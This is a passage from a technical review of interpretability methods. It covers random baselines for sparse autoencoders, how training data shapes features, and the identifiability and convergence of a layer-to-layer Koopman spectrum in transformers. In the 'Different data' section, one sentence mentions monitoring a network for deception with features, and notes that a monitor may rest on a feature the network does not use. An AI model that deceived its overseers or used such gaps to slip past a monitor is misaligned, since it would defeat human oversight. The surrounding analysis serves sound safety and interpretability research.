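The interpretability score has other weaknesses. One feature of the trained model responded to "Kre" in names such as Kreiger and Kregen. Its description wrongly mentioned words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or renewal, but still scored 0.96. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with very few atoms and only four active per token had clearly lower explained variance than the standard ones, but similar interpretability scores.

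Trained and random networks did differ in how widely a feature's activity spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread by its entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay low in the random ones. Their sample from the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, included features for "trainers", "papers" and "Fest". High entropy isn't good in itself, since the control's features also had high entropy because they responded to arbitrary tokens. The trained models stood out because some of their features combined high entropy with a good score. One feature at layer 20, which responded to parts of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, had an entropy of 0.64 and scored 0.90, whereas a feature of the control with an entropy of 0.56 scored 0.50.

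The scores are probably similar because random networks preserve sparse structure that is already in their input. If the input is x = Dz and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has a different dictionary but the same sparse code. Every occurrence of a token starts from the same embedding, so an SAE on a random network can still devote an atom to each common token. Real layers are not linear, but when Heap and colleagues passed synthetic data through a small random network with ReLU, sparse codes could still reconstruct the output. Random networks even made Gaussian input, which has no sparse structure, look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or creating it matters more in transformers.

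The size of the SAEs may explain why the gap was wider in small models. Each SAE had 64 atoms per dimension, which gives 262,144 atoms for Pythia-6.9B but only 32,768 for Pythia-70M. The Pythia vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the smallest SAE had too few atoms for each token to have its own.

The first version of the paper, more broadly titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, drew replies from other researchers. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributes the similar scores to single-token features, which are the easiest kind to describe. Another blames the evaluation method and would bet that features from random networks are much worse on inspection. The thread also quotes a control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. They found single-token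 features too, but could not make sense of most of the other features.

These replies are compatible with the paper's current version, which claims only that a high average score does not establish that an SAE has found learned computation. Two sets of features can have the same average score and still be very different. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones. They cite chess, where an SAE extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network. A useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare or tied to one token, so the input alone does not supply it in sparse form.

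A feature is not necessarily an artefact just because it also appears in a random network. Information about the current token helps predict the next one, so a trained language model may use a single-token feature that an untrained network only passes along.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE. They began with synthetic data, where they could count the true features an SAE recovered. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active per sample on average, and the SAEs had the correct width and sparsity.

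When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each atom) recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 true features had a BatchTopK atom with a similarity above 0.8. The TopK result shows that the data were sufficient to determine the dictionary, so the other designs must have failed in training.

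A wrong dictionary can easily explain 67% of the variance here. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it explains about 12% of the squared length. Repeating the search on the remainder until 20 atoms are used would explain more than 90%. An SAE's encoder is weaker than such a search, but it could do much worse and still explain 67%.

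In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 16 samples to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. These percentages overstate the loss in a typical sample, because the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. But anyone looking for a rare feature would probably not find it, and the explained variance would not show that it was missing.

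The features in these data were independent. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true dictionary. Its average best similarity was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on sparsity. The other designs averaged between 0.31 and 0.50, even though they explained 77–89% of the variance.

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on real activations, each with restricted training. A *frozen decoder* keeps its atoms at their random starting directions while the encoder trains normally. A *soft-frozen decoder* lets atoms move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A *frozen encoder* has random weights, and training adjusts only its thresholds and the decoder's atoms.

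They tested these SAEs in two ways besides reconstruction and automated description. One was sparse probing, here the accuracy of predicting a property of a text from the single best feature or the best five. The other, causal editing, replaces some of the coefficients for one word with those for another. With coefficients from "Tokyo" in place of those for "Paris", for instance, the model should put Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 73,728 atoms and 160 active per token, the results were:

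| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated description and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, where chance is 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to establish that features are meaningful.

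"Match" is too strong a word, because neither baseline does as well as fully trained SAEs on both probing and editing. The paper's summary compares baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing with 0.72 on each for fully trained SAEs, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher single-feature probing accuracy in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons do not establish equality either.

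Some of the ties in causal editing are weak evidence, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by failing completely on the target fact and leaving everything else alone. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Layer 12 is more informative, because the fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs scored more than 0.2 above the no-change score, while the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it.

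It also matters which part of the SAE is random. Automated description and probing depend only on when a feature is active, not on its atom, and an encoder can still learn when features should be active if only the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is therefore the stricter test for these two measures, and it led to worse results on both. The results were still better than chance, perhaps because searching tens of thousands of random features will find a few that happen to track the property. The activations also come from a trained network, so even a random direction can pick up something the network has learned.

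The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because a similarity of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. An atom that started at right angles to a true feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has virtually no chance of lying within reach of any atom, but their calculation is for an exact match, and a partial match may be enough for these tests. When they required a similarity of 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The precise direction of the atoms therefore seems to matter little for these scores.

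At least one causal test separates the frozen decoder from trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who receives a gift. The frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries at controlling this circuit through changes to a few features. It is therefore sensible to report random baselines next to every score, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend, and to interpret the gap between the two scores separately for each test.

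Random baselines show how high a worthless dictionary can score, but not whether a perfect one would score higher. To test this, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to compare SAEs that have random weights or shuffled atoms with an oracle whose atoms and codes are exactly the true ones. A benchmark that doesn't rank the oracle well above the random SAEs is no use for choosing between trained SAEs.

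### Different data

Neither kind of randomisation shows whether a feature belongs to the network or to the text a researcher happened to use. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give a short description of the activations at one layer. Features of the model give the simplest description of the whole network's computation as a graph of causes and effects.

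A dictionary can learn features that reflect the data rather than the network's computation when the data have structure that the network ignores. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will lie on some version of that curve, and a dictionary may devote many atoms to segments of it, although nothing in the network depends on the curve. An SAE trained on pairs that lie elsewhere would not learn those atoms, so changing the data would show that they reflect the curve rather than the network's computation.

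This is the general form of the earlier thought experiment about Wikipedia citations. Training the SAE on the network's own training text would rule out that case, but *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* points out that a concept can be common in the training text without the network using it, because a network has limited capacity and learns only regularities that improve its predictions. The post proposes a test that needs no dataset, in which someone tries to tell five real SAE features from five made-up ones with similar properties, using the network's weights and its behaviour on a single prompt. This should be possible if SAE features are features of the model, because in small models of superposition the weights visibly favour the true feature directions.

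It is less clear how much the data matter in practice. The Apollo post reports that SAE features depend heavily on the SAE's training data, but gives no figures. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had each model generate the training text for its own SAE, starting from only a start-of-text marker. They expected text unfamiliar to the model to produce spurious features and make training less reproducible.

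For Pythia-2.8B, two SAEs trained with different seeds on the model's own text shared 29% of their features. The share was 23% with text written by Pythia-1.4B, 22% with each of two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% with a third. Pythia had not been trained to follow instructions. These results fit the hypothesis, but for Pythia-1.4B the share was 71% both with its own text and with two of the three instruction collections. In four of five other models, SAEs shared more features when trained on ordinary web text than on self-generated text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already familiar to these models and more varied than their own text. Each figure compares SAEs trained on the same text, so the results show that the choice of text affects reproducibility, but not how similar dictionaries trained on different texts would be.

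Cho and colleagues also count "fake features", which they define as features active on more than 10% of random token sequences. SAEs trained on self-generated text had fewer of these in five of seven models. But this measure mostly detects features that are active too often. It would miss the sort of feature the thought experiment describes, because a feature for Wikipedia citations would hardly ever be active on random tokens.

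Whether the distinction matters depends on how the feature will be used. A feature of the data is enough for sorting or searching activations. One commenter on the Apollo post argues that safety cannot be judged from the network alone, because the same weights may be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another. That is a good reason to study the data as well, but it doesn't solve the earlier problem of monitoring for deception with a feature that the network doesn't use.

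### A convincing combination

A feature could pass all three controls and still play no part in the network's computation. The Apollo post gives an example in which ten neurons jointly approximate x². The next layer uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, but dictionary learning cannot identify that direction from the activations. Training produced this structure, so a random network would not have it. Much of it would also remain if the values of x changed, and separate SAEs might find the same structure. Detecting the mismatch would require examining how the next layer uses the activations.

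A convincing case for a particular feature therefore needs several kinds of evidence. For example, one GPT-2 feature, for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, recurred across training runs. To rule out the text as its only source, one would train an SAE on a randomised GPT-2 and look for a feature active on the same passages. Comparing atoms would not help, because directions in the two networks are unrelated. One would also retrain on other text with enough expressions of purpose, including text that GPT-2 wrote, and check that the feature recurs.

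To rule out the dictionary's size as the explanation, the feature should beat the best candidate from a frozen SAE of equal size on the same test. Agreement between seeds also helps, because random atoms fail this test. Even if two soft-frozen atoms from different runs had each moved as far as possible towards the same feature, their similarity would typically be only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. However, agreement between seeds needs its own baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with little training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while agreement between seeds is within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

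Finally, removing the feature should change how GPT-2 continues a sentence about someone's purpose. The change should occur through the expected pathway and be larger than the change from removing a random direction of equal strength.

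## Recovering the spectrum of layer-to-layer dynamics

An SAE learns from the activations at one layer, and researchers must then work out how the rest of the network uses its features. Dhor and Chen instead study how a layer changes the activations it receives. They summarise this change in a short list of numbers, the depth spectrum (which they call the Koopman spectrum), and prove that data determine it under certain assumptions. The spectrum avoids some ambiguities that affect a dictionary, but it still depends on several of the researcher's choices.

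### From a layer to a matrix

Consider one token's residual stream, x, as it enters a transformer layer. The layer first adds the output of attention, u, which brings in information from other tokens. It then adds the output of a feedforward network, m, which acts on the sum. The stream at the next layer is therefore

x′ = x + u + m(x + u).

Depth plays the role of time in this equation. The stream is the state of a system that changes step by step, and Dhor and Chen treat u as an external input.

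Because m is nonlinear, no matrix turns x into x′ exactly. In the 1930s Bernard Koopman proposed tracking functions of a system's state instead of the state itself, which can make a nonlinear system linear. Suppose a system has two coordinates, with a′ = 0.9a and b′ = 0.4b + 0.4a². The second rule is nonlinear because of its a² term. But (a²)′ = 0.81a², so the next values of a, b and a² are all weighted sums of their current values, and a 3 × 3 matrix describes the system exactly.

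The span of a list of functions is the set of all their weighted sums. The example works because the span is invariant, meaning that one step of the dynamics turns any function in the span into another function in the span. Such lists are hard to find, and *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2015) describes choosing one as an open challenge. Adding functions can even increase the prediction error. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) uses a system much like the one above, but with a sine and a small b² term in the rule for b. The functions 1, a and a² still have an invariant span. Adding b gives a worst relative error of 4.8% in predicting a function one step ahead, and adding b² as well raises it to 82.3%.

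For a transformer, Dhor and Chen use a list Ψ(x) of N functions, usually 32. Some are projections of the stream onto its leading principal directions, the orthogonal directions along which activations vary most. The others are random Fourier features, which are waves along random directions. The model of a layer is

Ψ(x′) = AΨ(x) + Bu + error.

To estimate A and B, they run the network on text, record x, u and x′ at M token positions, and minimise the sum of squared errors. This is ordinary linear regression, which has an explicit solution, so it needs no random starting point and cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum as SAE training can.

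### Why the eigenvalues

The entries of A depend on how one writes the functions. If T is an invertible matrix, the functions TΨ(x) have the same span as Ψ(x). Leaving out u and the error,

TΨ(x′) = TAΨ(x) = (TAT⁻¹)TΨ(x),

so the change of basis replaces A with TAT⁻¹. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which Av = λv, where v is some nonzero vector called an eigenvector. It follows that (TAT⁻¹)(Tv) = TAv = λ(Tv). The eigenvector changes from v to Tv, but λ stays the same.

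The functions a and a² from the example give a 2 × 2 check. Suppose someone uses a + a² and a − a² instead. With semicolons between rows,

T = (1, 1; 1, −1), A = (0.9, 0; 0, 0.81), TAT⁻¹ = (0.855, 0.045; 0.045, 0.855).

Every entry has changed, but the eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.81, because they must add up to the sum of the new matrix's diagonal, 1.71, and their product must equal its determinant, 0.855² − 0.045² = 0.729.

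In the earlier example with independent Gaussians, rotating a dictionary produced a different dictionary that fitted the data equally well. Here the original and rotated functions describe the same map, so sparsity is not needed to choose between them. Only the order of the eigenvalues remains ambiguous, but the eigenvalues are much less informative than a dictionary. They show whether the layer amplifies some combination of the functions (absolute value above 1) or shrinks it (below 1), but we can't use them to determine what the combination means.

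The argument also requires the same T on both sides of the layer. Doubling all the functions at the next layer only would double every eigenvalue. The eigenvalues therefore depend on the choice to use the same functions at both layers, which is natural because all layers read from and write to the same stream.

### What the theorem guarantees

Dhor and Chen prove their main result for a single layer under these conditions:

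- the span is invariant for every fixed value of the input u;
- no function in the list is close to a weighted sum of the others;
- the inputs vary in every direction and are uncorrelated with the lifted activations Ψ(x);
- the inputs and lifted activations rarely take extreme values;
- A has a full set of eigenvectors, and they are not too close to linearly dependent.

If the eigenvalues of A are also well separated and M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated eigenvalues can be paired with the true ones so that the largest error is at most

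C·κ·√((N + log(1/δ))/M).

Here κ is the condition number of the eigenvector matrix, which is 1 when the eigenvectors are orthogonal and grows as they approach linear dependence. C depends on the size of A, the spread of the data and how independent the functions are. For a fixed list of functions, the error therefore shrinks as M^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of samples halves it.

The averages that enter the regression have sampling errors of order M^(−1/2), so the estimate of A has an error of the same order. By the Bauer–Fike theorem, each estimated eigenvalue then lies within κ times the error in A of some true eigenvalue.

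Fassler, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator*, prove the same rate for this kind of regression on general dynamical systems, not only transformers. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) credits Nüske and colleagues with finite-data bounds in 2023 that extend to systems with inputs. Chen and colleagues had already proved in 2025 that data determine SAE feature directions almost exactly when features rarely occur together, although Dhor and Chen believe that theirs is the first identifiability theorem for an object used in mechanistic interpretability.

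A regression with linearly independent functions and varied inputs has exactly one best solution, whether or not the span is invariant. If the span is invariant, the eigenvalues of A are also eigenvalues of the layer's average action on functions. Otherwise, they belong only to the best linear approximation within the chosen span, and more data do not remove the resulting bias, as Dhor and Chen acknowledge.

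Even with an invariant span, the equation with a single matrix A is usually an approximation. Invariance for each fixed u gives a separate matrix for each input, Ψ(x′) = A_uΨ(x), and the A in the theorem is the average of these matrices over inputs. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (Shang, Haseli and colleagues, 2026) shows that for AΨ(x) + Bu to be exact when the state itself is in the span, the next state must be an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a term that does not depend on the input). In a transformer, m acts nonlinearly on x + u, so this condition fails.

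Dhor and Chen also prove that no method can improve on the M^(−1/2) rate. If every measurement of the next layer has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the worst-case average error of any method is at least σ/(8√(gM)), where g is the mean square of one lifted coordinate. They prove this by comparing two diagonal matrices that differ in a single entry by about σ/√(2gM). M noisy samples are not enough to tell the two matrices apart reliably, so any method must make an error of this order on at least one of them.

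But a transformer layer adds no such noise. If the equation with A and B held exactly, 96 suitable samples would be enough to solve for both matrices with 32 functions and 64 input coordinates. In practice, the error comes from whatever the linear model leaves out. The lower bound therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that M^(−1/2) is the best possible rate for real networks. The upper bound grows with the number of functions, N, but the lower bound does not, so the best dependence on N is still unknown.

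### Eigenvalues need fewer samples than eigenvectors

A small error in a matrix can change its eigenvectors greatly. The matrices (1.001, 0; 0, 1) and (1, 0.001; 0.001, 1) differ by at most 0.001 in every entry. The first has eigenvalues 1.001 and 1, and the second has 1.001 and 0.999, so these also differ by at most 0.001. But the eigenvectors of the first lie along the axes, and those of the second lie along the diagonals, 45 degrees away. The eigenvectors of A can be determined only if the error in A is small compared with the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. The smallest gap in the fit for GPT-2 Small was about 0.003.

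Recovering the set of eigenvalues does not require such a gap. If two true eigenvalues are very close, it may be unclear which estimate belongs to which, but this makes little difference to the set. If each estimate lies within a distance r, given by the Bauer–Fike theorem, of some true eigenvalue, the estimated and true eigenvalues can be paired so that no pair is more than (2N − 1)r apart. Dhor and Chen use this bound to state a second version of their theorem that does not assume separated eigenvalues.

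They then calculate two sample thresholds for GPT-2 Small, about 10⁷ for the eigenvalues and 6.4 × 10¹⁶ for the eigenvectors. The eigenvector calculation includes a factor of κ², about 56,000, that is missing from their main theorem. Without this factor, the threshold is about 10¹². Both eigenvector thresholds are far above the 400,000 samples they used, so the difference has no practical effect.

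The second version of the theorem has a smaller threshold, but its guarantee is weak. With 10⁷ samples and 32 functions, it limits the eigenvalue error only to 31.5, although the largest eigenvalues are close to 1. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would require about 10¹⁴ samples. As with the worst-case bounds for dictionaries, actual errors are probably much smaller, but this has to be confirmed by measurement.

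One measurement on GPT-2 Small suggests that eigenvectors are hard to recover. Dhor and Chen repeatedly selected the 16 eigenvector directions that contributed most to a particular behaviour, using an independent sample of data each time. The resulting subspaces had a median agreement of 0.29, where identical subspaces would score 1.

### Split-half tests

Nobody knows the true A for a real network, so Dhor and Chen measured whether estimates of it agree. They split the samples into two halves from separate documents, fitted A to each half, and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the eigenvalues of the two fits. They recorded the largest distance between paired eigenvalues and repeated this for increasing sample size M. If the distance shrinks as M^(−1/2), a log-log plot of distance against M has a slope of −0.5. Ten times as much data then divides the distance by 3.2, compared with only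 1.9 for a slope of −0.286.

They ran the same test with a control list made of projections onto 32 random directions. These are the slopes for a layer in the middle of each network:

| Model | Chosen functions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.286 | −0.290 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −0.329 | −0.240 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | −0.406 |

The spectrum converges in every case, but only Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest of the three models, reaches the predicted rate, and only for the largest error. Qwen's slope is −0.338 for the median error and −0.375 for the mean, while on GPT-2 Small all three measures agree closely. Dhor and Chen infer that some of Qwen's eigenvalues converge faster than the rest and determine the maximum. In a separate comparison of estimators at the same layer of Qwen, ordinary regression had a slope of only −0.289, so the match with the predicted rate may also depend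 on details of the setup.

Changing the number of samples per document had no consistent effect on the slower convergence seen in the smaller models. A regression designed to resist extreme values gave nearly the same results as the ordinary one in seven of eight settings. The number of functions mattered more. On GPT-2 Small, the slope was −0.504 with eight functions and −0.239 with 128, and Gemma showed a similar change.

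Dhor and Chen favour the explanation that the slope depends on how large M is relative to each fit's threshold. Across 30 combinations of model, list and N, slopes tended to steepen as this ratio grew, but the rank correlation was only −0.28, and the two Qwen series showed the opposite trend. Whether M exceeded the threshold did not determine the convergence rate either. The fit with random directions on GPT-2 Small converged slowly even though M was three times its threshold, while Qwen reached the predicted rate with M at about a quarter of its threshold.

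Close eigenvalues with nearly parallel eigenvectors may account for part of the shortfall. The matrix (0.9, 1; 0, 0.9) has 0.9 as a double eigenvalue. Changing its zero to 0.0001 moves the eigenvalues to 0.89 and 0.91, which is a hundred times the size of the change. The shift grows with the square root of the change, so if errors in the matrix shrink as M^(−1/2), errors in these eigenvalues shrink only as M^(−1/4). The theorem excludes this matrix, but one close to it behaves the same way until the error in A is very small. That would fit the slopes near −0.25 and the steeper slopes with fewer functions, since eight eigenvalues are less likely to be close together than 128.

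Convergence of the spectrum does not establish that the functions span an invariant space. Projections onto random directions are linear functions of x, so their span would be invariant under a nonlinear layer only by accident. Their spectra still converged, and on GPT-2 Small they converged as fast as those of the chosen functions. A split-half test measures sampling error for one fixed list of functions. It cannot reveal an error that both halves share, just as agreement between SAE seeds cannot reveal an error that all the seeds share.

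### Whether the spectrum belongs to the network

Dhor and Chen's theorem fixes the spectrum only for a given layer and a given span, which is narrower than their strongest claim, that the spectrum is a fingerprint intrinsic to the model. In the example with a′ = 0.9a, the functions a and a² give the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.81, and adding a³ gives a third, 0.729. All three belong to the system. Mezić and colleagues state the general rule that the product of two eigenfunctions (functions that one step multiplies by a constant) is another eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the product of theirs. A nonlinear system can therefore have infinitely many eigenvalues, and the choice of span determines which of them the matrix contains.

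If the span is not invariant, some of the eigenvalues may not be eigenvalues of the system. Mezić and colleagues call these spurious and note that they depend on both the functions and the data. Suppose that a′ = 0.5a + 0.5a³ and the list contains only a. Regression gives an eigenvalue of 0.8 if the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, but 0.575 if they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, although the system and the span are the same. The spans that Dhor and Chen chose were only approximately invariant. The length of the prediction error was 30% of the length of the lifted activations on GPT-2 Small, 18% on Gemma and 15% on Qwen.

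The choice of text can affect the spectrum even when the span is invariant, because A is an average over inputs. For example, if a′ = ua and u is either 0.5 or 1, the span of a is invariant for each u, but A is 0.75 if both values are equally common and 0.6 if u is 0.5 four times out of five. Text that leads to different attention outputs could change a transformer's spectrum in the same way. Dhor and Chen write that different datasets recover the same spectrum up to a known error, but they ran their convergence tests only on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Comparing two halves of that collection doesn't test whether computer code would give the same spectrum.

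Each layer also has its own spectrum. The eigenvalues of adjacent layers typically differed by 3 to 12 times the split-half distance, depending on the model, and fitting a separate matrix for each layer cut the prediction error by 16% to 39% compared with using one matrix for all layers. This weakens the analogy with time. In an ordinary dynamical system, an eigenvalue of 0.9 means that a component shrinks to 0.9ᵏ of its size after k steps, but a transformer's matrix changes from layer to layer, so each eigenvalue describes only a single step.

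Dhor and Chen offer one piece of evidence that the eigenvalues reflect a real property of the network. In GPT-2 Small, the length of the residual stream grows by a factor of 1.111 per layer. When they added the logarithm of this length to the list of functions, the largest eigenvalue was 1.137. The growth factor and largest eigenvalue were 1.077 and 1.107 for Gemma, and 1.326 and 1.291 for Qwen. The two values are close in each model, but the theory does not directly predict this. If the length grows by a factor g per layer, it has the eigenvalue g, but its logarithm only increases by a constant, log g, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. The match may come from other functions in the list that grow along with the stream.

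### Attention as an external input

Treating attention as an external input is a more serious problem, because the network computes the attention output from the same residual stream. At the middle layers, some combination of the inputs had a correlation of 0.82 with a combination of the lifted activations on GPT-2 Small, 0.96 on Gemma and 0.95 on Qwen. But the lifted activations explained only 8% to 22% of the total variation in the inputs, so the dependence is concentrated in a few directions.

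The alternative is to remove the predictable part of the input before fitting A. Let CΨ(x) be the best linear prediction of u from the lifted activations, and r the remainder. Then

AΨ(x) + Bu = (A + BC)Ψ(x) + Br,

so the new regression returns A + BC instead of A. The two matrices answer different questions. A describes how the next layer depends on the current state if attention's output stays fixed, and A + BC also includes the way attention responds to the state. If A, B and C were the single numbers 0.9, 1 and 0.1, the eigenvalue would change from 0.9 to 1, and a component that seemed to decay would persist instead.

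Dhor and Chen found that this change moved the spectrum by 6.8 times the split-half distance on GPT-2 Small, 9.1 times on Gemma and 5.2 times on Qwen. They report both versions, treat the first as primary because it follows their definition, and call the choice the sharpest open modelling question in their framework. But their theorem assumes that inputs and lifted activations are uncorrelated, and only the second version meets this condition by construction, which is a reason to prefer it.

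Other work does not settle whether to include attention in the layer map or treat it as an external input. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) treats a whole layer, including attention, as one map without external input. *InputDSA* (2025) warns that external inputs can distort comparisons between dynamical systems. Separating attention may therefore help when comparing networks, while including it gives a fuller account of how information at one position changes.

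### Comparing networks

If the spectrum is a fingerprint, we should be able to use it to compare networks. Dhor and Chen propose a test that treats two models as different if the distance between their spectra exceeds the split-half distance within each model. They applied it at three relative depths to GPT-2 Small, Gemma, Qwen and three versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in the seed for their initial weights. Counting each pair once per depth, the test separated all 36 pairs from different model families and all nine pairs of Pythia versions. The closest Pythia pair was 4.64 times the split-half distance apart.

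This result is consistent with the identifiability theorem. Networks trained from different seeds have different weights, so a fingerprint of an individual network should distinguish them. But the test was meant to detect when different networks have learned the same thing, and it cannot do that if it never finds a match.

Dhor and Chen accept that the test fails in this form. They reply that the split-half distance accounts only for sampling error with a fixed list of functions, whereas each model in the comparison has its own list, fitted to its own activations. Because the spans are only approximately invariant, using different lists adds a difference that does not shrink with more data. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a distance between two spectra could come from the networks or from the lists. Fitting the same network several times with newly drawn random functions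 would help separate the two, since any difference between these fits beyond sampling error would come from the lists.

They also point out that the distances still contain information. A random pair of networks from different families had a 0.75 probability of being farther apart than a random pair of Pythia versions, measured by the largest eigenvalue distance, or 0.84 by a measure less sensitive to single eigenvalues. At the middle layers the second figure rose to 0.97, though it is based on only three pairs of Pythia versions. They recommend using pairs of networks trained from different seeds as the baseline instead of the split-half distance. The test would then be relative, measuring whether two networks differ more than two training runs of the same design do.

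Two networks with identical spectra can still compute different things. Dhor and Chen state that models with the same spectrum are indistinguishable under simple interventions, but this is true only if one can also choose different coordinates for each model. The matrices (0.9, 0; 0, 0.81) and (0.9, 5; 0, 0.81) have the same eigenvalues. Adding 1 to the second coordinate leaves the first coordinate of the next layer unchanged under the first matrix and raises it by 5 under the second. If the output depends on the first coordinate, the same intervention has no effect through that coordinate in one model and a large effect in the other.

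## High-variance directions and the information later layers receive

An SAE's reconstruction error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Omitting a component that makes up half of the variance adds ten times as much error as omitting one that makes up 5%, regardless of how later layers use them. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error assigns capacity by distance in activation space rather than by what can still be predicted from the reconstruction. The effect on a later layer also depends on how strongly that layer responds to the missing component, so a dictionary could explain nearly all the variance and still omit information the network relies on.

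### How well variance tracks use

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify two properties of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified both correctly on new data, and its final step computed both from the same layer in the same way. Yet the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. The gap narrowed when the network learned the nonlinear property first, so learning order explains part of it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) concludes that autoencoders trained on squared error may neglect features that matter to the computation.

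In language models the evidence is more mixed. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, restricted GPT-2's residual stream to its leading principal directions in blocks 3 to 8. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 directions and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was 145. However, a few tokens with enormous activations may account for most of the variance, so these percentages may not reflect how much of a typical token's activation was preserved. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which also disturbs SAE training.

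Salfati also compared the 128 leading principal directions at one layer of Mistral 7B with the 128 directions that best predicted the final layer. The two sets overlapped by 4%, close to the 3% expected of two random 128-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions. But the fit used just 8,192 tokens. With so few samples per dimension, the method can find strong correlations in noise, so some of the predictive directions may be spurious.

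Other measurements suggest that variance and downstream effect are related on average. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tested about 1,000 directions at each of several blocks and found that feedforward layers preserved high-variance directions better. At block 10, they shrank directions for whole concepts about half as much as random ones. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved activations equal distances in different directions. Moving them in directions drawn to match the activations' pattern of variance changed GPT-2's predictions more than moving them in directions drawn uniformly at random.

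Dhor and Chen found something similar for SAE features. They measured how well the current values of 32 features from a public SAE predicted the same features' values one layer later. When they chose the most frequently active features, the error was typically about twice that of the functions they had chosen for the depth spectrum. When they chose the highest-variance features, it was only 0.7 times as large. High variance is therefore some evidence that a feature persists, but the small network of Lampinen and colleagues shows that it is unreliable for any particular feature.

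### The dissociation theorem

Dhor and Chen study the same question using A, the matrix that predicts one layer's lifted activations from the previous layer's. They call its eigenvectors Koopman modes. A only rescales components along its eigenvectors, so these are natural candidates for the directions that carry information between layers. Their dissociation theorem is that if the principal directions of the lifted activations are all eigenvectors of A, then A must be normal, meaning it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors.

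The proof takes a few lines. Principal directions are orthogonal to each other, and we can give them length one. Let U be the matrix with these directions as its columns. If each is an eigenvector of A, then AU = UΛ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Because the columns of U are orthonormal, its inverse is its conjugate transpose U*. Multiplying by U* on the right gives

A = UΛU*,

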